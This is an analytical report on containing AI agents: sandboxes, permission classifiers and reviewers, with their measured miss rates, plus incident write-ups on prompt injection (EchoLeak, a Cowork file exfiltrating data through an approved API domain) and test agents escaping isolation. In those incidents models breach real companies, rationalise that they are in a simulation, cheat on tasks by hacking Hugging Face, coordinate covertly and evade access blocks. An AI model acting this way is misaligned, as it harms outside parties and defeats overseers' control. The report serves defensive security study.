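Anthropic also isolates its agents, using a different method in each of three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Claude Code uses a sandbox built from features of the user's operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer running on the user's real one.

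| Design | What the agent's code can reach | Cost | Reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server container (claude.ai) | Temporary files on the server | Container start-up, and no lasting workspace | None |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | Very little delay | Must understand commands to judge exceptions |
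| Local virtual machine (Cowork) | The folders that the user shares with it | Starting a whole second operating system | Chooses the folders, but needn't judge commands |

The Claude Code sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Most of the prompts it removed were for actions that could do only limited damage inside the boundary, so developers should have more attention for the rest. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. The sandbox also allows the agent to read files, so the ban on network access is the main protection for a stored password.

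A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply that ban to each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user's careless approval could get a command to run without it. Cowork's first version had no such process because the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, where nothing could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the security loss minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

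Anthropic chooses between these designs by matching the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. A developer can probably tell what a command for deleting temporary files will do, while the office worker shouldn't have to. Cowork's boundary would suit her, but it would mainly protect her computer. Once she connects her mailbox, a misled assistant can email the payroll file without touching the rest of her disk, so she would still need the approved list of recipients.

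Isolation also takes maintenance, since someone has to configure each new tool, and a tool that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation can also hide activity from the intrusion-detection software that many companies install on each computer. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, appears to that software as a single opaque process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

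In this case, a barrier that limits damage also weakens detection. If a misled agent starts deleting files in a shared folder, the virtual machine protects the rest of the disk, but the company's monitoring software may not raise the alarm that would have stopped the deletion partway. The tradeoff looks good for files the agent can't reach, but more doubtful for the shared folder, where recovery depends on somebody noticing the damage in time. Cowork partly addresses this by letting users share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting.

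### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and does more than the user wanted, it is mistaken about what a command will affect, hostile text has taken control of it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly on overeagerness and mistakes, for which it had real examples, but the classifier blocks actions the same way whatever the cause.

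The agent can read and search files without review by the classifier. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which is itself a Claude model. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons at length and makes the final decision.

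The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a web page can't mislead it directly. For example, if a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation" and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the tool call without the file's text, and the user's messages contain no such request. The classifier is therefore more independent of the agent than a scanner that reads the same hostile text. However, it can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

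A separate probe reads the tool results. When a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads that result.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the product returns to manual prompts. Because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, the product can tolerate more of them than if each one stopped the work.

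### False alarms and misses

Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear those actions but can't block any that the first stage allowed. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. In 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage cuts false blocks from 850 to 40.

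Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much damage a missed dangerous action does. Suppose again that 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous and a false block costs $5. For every 10,000 calls, the second stage then saves about $4,050 but misses about 0.1 more dangerous actions, so it is worth having unless an average miss costs more than about $39,000. If a false block costs only 50 cents, because the agent simply tries again, the break-even point falls to about $3,900. A mistake in a production database can easily cost more than that, which fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

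The 17 percent figure comes from about 9 misses in 52 actions. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic's sample wasn't random, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases. The miss rate on the thousand synthetic leaks is more precise, but it applies to attacks that Anthropic generated itself.

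In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits. A better detector of hostile text wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from how briefly people describe what they want.

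### Later tests of auto mode

By August, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had used.

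Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

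Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without the checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

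One customer, Gusto, reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10 percent of sessions, and Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is effective. The blocks could equally be false alarms, since at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

The least favourable result comes from a study done outside the company, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the dangerous actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. For instance, when the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's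 state. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, but it still missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They tested the April version, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules. Part of the gap they found remains. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, most edits in the project folder still skip review. But when the agent commits or pushes changes, the classifier now checks for some dangerous ones, including changes that would send secrets elsewhere when the code runs. This check comes too late if an edit has already done harm.

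### From preview to default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans, and the current version uses it by default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations with special settings for American health data still start with manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, which brings it to people who have never used a command line. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

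Some of the surrounding rules don't depend on the classifier's judgement. Auto mode suspends the broad rules that would let any Python program run, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Users can also write rules that forbid an action in every mode. The documentation gives the example of a user who tells the agent "don't push". The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but rereads it from the conversation each time. In a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and drop the instruction, whereas a written rule against pushing would still apply.

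Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial still got through. He describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some model files with a small helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Downloading files before a test is ordinary, so a classifier would have little basis for blocking the command. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

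### Why OpenAI compares attacks to lies

OpenAI reached a similar view from its experience with ChatGPT. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack email opened like a normal follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and listed some plausible tasks. It then claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

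An input scanner can detect a crude command to ignore previous instructions. To identify this email as an attack, it would need information on whether the validation system exists, who runs it and whether the company has agreed to use it. OpenAI concludes that detecting a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It found that scanners placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks.

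OpenAI wants AI agents to be both trained and restricted, as customer service workers are. Companies train these workers but also cap the refunds they can issue, because some callers will invent complaints and some of those lies will work. Detection is still useful. In most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of, the model's training led it to refuse, and the other safeguards mattered only in the remaining cases. OpenAI gives no figures for either group.

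OpenAI borrows source-sink analysis from conventional software security to decide where those other safeguards should go. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For the office worker's assistant, a stranger's email is a source, and the tools for sending mail and paying invoices are sinks. The company can't remove the source without making the assistant useless, but it can put a check on each path from the email to a sink. Willison's trifecta concerns the path that leads to a leak of private data.

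### Safe Url

Following a link can be a sink too, because opening a URL sends that URL to the site's owner. Suppose instructions on a hostile page cause an agent to load an image from an attacker's site, with the user's home address added to the end of the URL. The attacker can then read the home address in the site's logs, and the user may never see that anything loaded.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted websites isn't a sufficient defence. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a reputable address and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also block much of the web, and people would learn to click through the frequent warnings.

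OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks the exact URL instead. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records the URLs it finds on public pages. The agent may open those automatically, since a URL that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If a URL hasn't been recorded, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another source or shows the user a warning. A URL with someone's home address added to it would almost certainly fail the check.

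Safe Url is mostly a limiting barrier, since it depends only on whether the address is in the index, although OpenAI describes it as a way to detect leaks. The warning is a detecting barrier, like any request for approval, but it appears only for unfamiliar addresses, so it should tire users less than a prompt before every action.

Safe Url doesn't guarantee that a page's contents are true or that the page won't mislead the agent. In principle, an attacker could also publish many harmless-looking pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and have the agent leak information through its choice of which to open. Each choice would reveal very little, much like the request for a quote that reveals whether a budget is above £10,000.

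OpenAI offers a setting called Lockdown Mode for people who want stronger protection. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off several features entirely, including Agent Mode and Deep Research. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says most users don't need it. OpenAI first offered the setting only to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Willison (2026) approves of its fixed rules but points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't give robust protection against a determined data thief. That seems fair, and the setting also shows how much usefulness OpenAI thinks it would have to give up to protect everyone this way.

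### Sandbox first, reviewer at the edge

Codex uses both kinds of barrier, starting with a sandbox that limits where it can write and normally blocks network access. It must ask for approval to act outside the sandbox. With the Auto-review setting, another AI agent answers the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation stresses that this changes only who reviews the request, not the sandbox's limits.

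Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the sandbox and auto-review work together, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

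In tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2 percent of injections when the test also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. The tests are too different to rank Auto-review against auto mode, which caught 83 percent of real overeager actions. On OpenAI's real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the sample it reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues compared it with requests that users had approved, which is a rather weak test of judgement if those users approved almost everything.

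The reviewer's developers report that attackers sometimes misled it into approving commands in their tests. It also can't see what happens inside the sandbox, so a model that deliberately hid its intentions could do harmful work there. Such a model could also write a request that looked innocent. OpenAI therefore adds fixed limits for its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a setup in which Codex has to use the sandbox and can reach expected internet destinations, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

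### Where the companies differ

Anthropic's stated principle is to contain the agent through its environment first, then steer the model's behaviour. The company reasons that better training has made failures less likely, but the damage a single failure could do keeps growing as agents gain more access. OpenAI similarly advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed. Both companies treat their reviewers as one layer of protection, and neither claims that a reviewer can replace a sandbox.

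Their coding agents apply these principles differently. In Codex's usual setup, an action goes to the reviewer only if it would leave the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode and its sandbox are separate settings that a user can combine, so on a computer without the sandbox, protection depends much more on the classifier. Anthropic says it designed auto mode for that situation. A classifier is easier to offer to everyone because it needs little configuration, which may explain why auto mode became the default. But without a sandbox, a harmful action that the classifier misses does more damage. Cowork follows Anthropic's principle more closely, because it runs code inside a virtual machine from the start.

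When a Claude Code user turns on both the sandbox and the classifier, the agent has to name the internet hosts that a command needs, because sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The classifier reviews the list along with the command, and if it approves, the sandbox allows connections only to those hosts and only for that command. In Willison's example, the classifier might well approve the helper program and the site it downloads from. If the helper then tried to send the stolen data to a different host, the sandbox should refuse the connection, even though the classifier had missed the attack.

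## What incident reports show

Sandboxes and lists of approved hosts fail too. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have described several such failures in enough detail to place them on a bow-tie diagram. In some cases, someone gave the agent a hostile instruction. In others, the agent broke into outside computers without one while trying to finish a test or research task.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed that an outsider could make it leak private data by sending the user one email, without the user clicking on anything. In the bow-tie diagram, the threat is an outside email and the consequence is a data leak, as in the payroll attack.

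*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three barriers. A scanner for planted instructions failed to detect it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't cover every way of writing a link. The page that displayed the answers could load content only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on one of those domains would fetch other addresses on request, which let the attack send the data out.

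The link filter and the list of approved domains are limits, and they failed differently from the scanner. A scanner that misses one attack may still catch the next, but a gap in a fixed rule lets through every attack that uses it until someone fixes the rule.

Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it and knew of no attacks on customers. A stricter limit that kept Copilot from searching private documents while an outsider's email was in the conversation would have prevented the leak, even after the other three barriers had failed. It would also have made the product less useful to people who want one assistant for their mail and files.

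### An approved domain in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can connect only to approved domains. These include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude, because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company reported an attack that used this address. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the API's domain was approved.

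Anthropic concluded that approving a domain also approves every function available there. Permission to contact the API had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. EchoLeak worked similarly, because approving the Microsoft domain also approved a service that fetched other addresses.

Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it carries that session's own credential. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Anthropic also notes that its established isolation software has been dependable, and that the component that failed was one it had written itself.

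A company could easily make the same mistake with the office worker's assistant. If the company approves a file-sharing site because staff keep documents there, the approval also covers any account an attacker opens on that site. A safer rule would specify the site, the company's own account and the permitted operation.

### When the user makes the request

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether a colleague would run a hostile prompt. The researcher emailed the colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs.

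For this prompt, the true success rate is probably between 80 and 99.9 percent. The rate may be different for other prompts, but the reason for it applies widely. Anthropic's detectors rely on what the user wants, and here the user had asked for the harmful step. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same. Either keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking uploads to unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the leak.

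The exercise also created a new threat. When staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

A barrier can also take effect too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to make code run before the user had answered. The fix each time was to delay reading the folder's settings until the user agreed.

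### Test environments left open

AI companies test how well new models can hack, often switching off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the test environment.

A common test is capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. In some of Anthropic's exercises, the machines had a live internet connection because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that gained unauthorised access to three real organisations:

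- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further.
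- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The main barrier meant to limit damage, a closed network, was never in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on that single layer. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

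That left the model's own judgement as the last barrier that could detect the problem. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. The registry's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the damage but was too late to protect the 15 systems.

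Simply testing whether the internet was reachable from inside the environment before each exercise could have prevented all of this. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation every time and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

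Models from three other companies got out of test environments run by Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another organisation's service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter. OpenAI also reported a case at Irregular. Raftari describes another, in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three organisations with one guessed password and credentials it had found in public. Google said the model stopped each time, but only after it had got in.

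The four companies whose models escaped shared a supplier. Because the escapes have this common cause, they are weaker evidence about test environments in general than four independent cases would be.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past a sandbox restriction during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The company was running the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal package service that could reach the internet.

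According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

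OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and an unauthorised user had control of it | Staff rebuilt it and removed a shared credential, and tests resumed on 7 July |
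| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The detector worked in June but the response failed, so a lower miss rate wouldn't have helped. Automatically stopping the test might have. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

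Several barriers shared one weakness, the package service. It gave agents a route to the internet and let them communicate when they were meant to work separately, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and added a second, independent layer of network isolation. Copying a fixed set of packages into each sandbox beforehand would have closed the same route, though some tasks might have lacked software they needed.

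OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also identifies the tasks as a cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck, would have reduced the threat before any barrier was needed.

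One GPT-5.6 Sol agent stole a Hugging Face credential that let it read information about a single server, but permissions blocked its attempts to go further. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not take back the data that had been copied. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company used an open model on its own computers instead.

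OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the incident if they had been running. The technical report adds that OpenAI's current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI ran these tests knowing what had happened, and an alert would have helped only with a better response than the one in June.

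Better training may also help. In a test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits decoys 56 percent of the time, while the newer Astra never did.

### The Medicare portal

Another internal OpenAI agent, also without the usual safeguards, broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks.

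The portal's own access control failed, and OpenAI didn't run that control. A list of approved websites might not have helped, since a public statistics portal is an obvious site to approve for this research. As with Cowork, approving the site would have given the agent access to everything it could reach there, including the flaw. Restricting the agent to stored copies of public pages would have prevented the breach, but also ruled out live queries.

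OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and had documented the incident by 12 August, but it didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Its email went to an inbox for public tips, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. According to Willison, OpenAI has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet.

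Products in everyday use can also harm people other than their users, even when there is no attacker. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discusses a personal assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. A booking system that let customers change only their own entries would have prevented the removal.

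### Why the limits failed

The right remedy depends on how a limit failed:

| What went wrong | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had closed the connection | The Anthropic and Meta tests at Irregular | Test the limit from inside before each run |
| The rule allowed more than its designers realised | EchoLeak, Cowork | Approve particular accounts and operations instead of whole domains |
| The agent broke through | Hugging Face, Medicare | Add a second limit that uses different software and credentials |

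Most of the earlier calculations assumed that a limit always works when something goes wrong. In one example, a limit reduced a rare $4.01 million loss to $100,000. If that limit fails 1 time in 20, the average loss is 0.05 × $4.01 million plus 0.95 × $100,000, or about $296,000. That is nearly three times the intended maximum, so a cheap test that finds a broken limit could be worth more than another safeguard.

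Any model can use an open connection, but a more capable model may also get past a limit that used to hold. This weakens an advantage that limits have over detectors. Rewording an email still can't raise a spending cap, but a skilled agent with a command line might find a flaw in the software that enforces the cap. The office worker's assistant can request only a few fixed operations, so it has far fewer ways to look for such a flaw.

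### What published cases leave out

A single incident can prove that an attack route exists. After the Cowork report, any company with a list of approved domains has good reason to check what an attacker could do at each one. But case reports can't establish how often limits or detectors fail. Ten published failures could come from a hundred attempts or a billion, and companies rarely announce that a payment cap blocked a fraudulent transfer.

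Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a rate. It found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. The review missed at least one incident. Raftari reports that Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, after examining sessions the first review had left out.

Other episodes became public only because outsiders found them. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers discovered OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki to communicate. The activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site. This suggests that the company knew about the activity, but it apparently chose not to disclose it.

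The published cases could also make limits look worse than detectors, because most of the 2026 break-ins happened in tests that lacked the usual product safeguards and so had few detectors that could fail.

The companies involved wrote much of the record themselves. The evidence is strongest for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face published its first account before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's later account agrees on the main events. Three outside investigators also spent six days at OpenAI, which is a short time to study tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from what the report itself notes.

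### Simulating the Hugging Face incident

Without measured rates, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a simulation with assumed ones. In their model, an outside organisation suffers harm only if five things happen: the agent cheats on its task, escapes its environment, gains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection. The probability of an incident is therefore

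P(cheats) × P(escapes) × P(gains access) × P(keeps it) × P(avoids detection)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. These probabilities depend on the agent's capability, the pressure and difficulty of its task, and the strength of four controls: isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation. Ozer and colleagues chose the distributions and the formulas themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, weak controls average about 0.29 and strong ones about 0.8. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of four arrangements, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation:

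| Controls | Runs that ended in an incident | Share of the risk with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% | 100% |
| Strong isolation only | 1.87% | 75% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% | 44% |
| All strong | 0.30% | 12% |

Monitoring appears to work better than isolation, but the model's structure gives monitoring an advantage because it reduces both the chance of keeping access and the chance of avoiding detection, while isolation reduces only the chance of escape. The ranking might change if isolation also made access harder to keep.

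Ozer and colleagues never tested strong credentials or authorisation alone. If the effects of isolation and monitoring multiplied, the two together would leave about 33 percent of the original risk. The full set of controls leaves 12 percent, so credentials and authorisation probably contribute a good deal, though the controls in the full set are also very slightly stronger.

To check the result, Ozer and colleagues randomly changed every coefficient by up to 25 percent, 300 times. The full set of controls always came out safest and the weak set worst. This was almost inevitable, because every control reduces risk in the model and a 25 percent change can't reverse that. They don't report whether monitoring stayed ahead of isolation, which a company choosing between the two would need to know.

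Ozer and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as forecasts, and small errors in the inputs compound. If each of the five probabilities were 20 percent higher than assumed, the chance of an incident would be about 2.5 times as high. Even with all four controls strong, a 0.3 percent chance per run would produce about 30 incidents in 10,000 runs.

The model also treats each run separately, whereas in the real incident OpenAI's agents told one another how to get out. It has no step for an alarm that staff see but don't act on, as happened on 27 June. A company could still use the five steps with its own measurements, such as how often a test agent escapes its sandbox and how long staff take to stop a run after an alarm.

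## What developers and security agencies say

In Ozer and colleagues' simulation, a company can switch its controls from weak to strong without effort or trade-offs. In practice, someone has to build each control, maintain it and convince colleagues that it's worth the lost time or features. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had tried to do this for their own agents. Security agencies have also published advice on which controls to use, but they say much less about the effort and trade-offs involved.

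### Thirty-five bow-ties

The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services. Before the interview, each developer rated a list of known agent risks by how relevant they were to their product. In an online interview of about an hour, they ranked five of the relevant risks, then picked one that their team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram of it.

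The interviewees listed the controls their team had applied for each cause and consequence on the diagram. The interviewer then asked what had made each control difficult and what the team had given up for it.

The risks included attacks on an agent's tools, but also agents that called the wrong tool or kept repeating the same step, so many of the controls were not meant for hostile input. In the interviews, 19 developers were concerned about the model's inaccuracy and 10 about attacks on the tools and data their agent used.

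### Detecting and limiting controls

Lee and colleagues grouped the controls by purpose. The last column of this table is not their classification. It applies the earlier test of whether a control would still work if nobody and nothing recognised the attack:

| Control | Developers who described it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows and answer formats | 15 | Limiting |
| Action validation | 14 | Detecting |
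| Data-flow sanitisation | 11 | Mostly detecting |
| Access control | 9 | Limiting, if code enforces it |
| Limits on tools and environment | 8 | Mostly limiting |
| Human approval | 7 | Detecting |
| Timeouts | 3 | Limiting |

Action validation often means that a second model checks the agent's output, reasoning or tool calls. Data-flow sanitisation filters what enters and leaves the agent, and it can be a form of detection or a limit. For example, some teams replaced personal information with dummy data. This is a limit if the software replaces everything in certain fields, but it relies on detection if a model has to find the personal details in ordinary text.

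Human approval is also partly a limit, since every action has to wait for it. Limits on tools include making actions reversible, which helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. A timeout stops an agent stuck in a loop but would do little against a leak that takes less than a second.

Access control is hard to classify. One developer's agent could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search, but a rule kept it from combining them. A bow-tie can easily miss dangerous combinations like this. The rule is a limit if ordinary code enforces it, but the IBM teams typically wrote their "agent policies" into the prompt, where they work only as long as the model obeys them. Eight developers worried about agents breaking such policies, and one said the constraints "are not really constraints". An attacker who can mislead the model can defeat these policies at the same time.

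The numbers in the table can't be added up to compare the two kinds, because one developer may be counted in several rows. The table also doesn't separate controls on causes from controls on consequences, so it can't show whether professionals balance the two sides of the bow-tie, as the professionals in Meland and colleagues' experiment did.

### Safer but less flexible

The main finding is that developers often reduced risk by reducing the autonomy that had made the product an agent. Some gave the agent easier problems or fewer tools, and others hard-coded part of its behaviour. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the search more adaptable but less repeatable. That developer said the agent now ran a "predefined workflow". Another said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

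Teams adopted fixed workflows mainly to make their agents predictable, which probably explains why this control ranks first in the table. Fixed workflows can also help against attacks, as CaMeL's fixed programs do. A company might therefore already have some useful limits that its security team didn't request.

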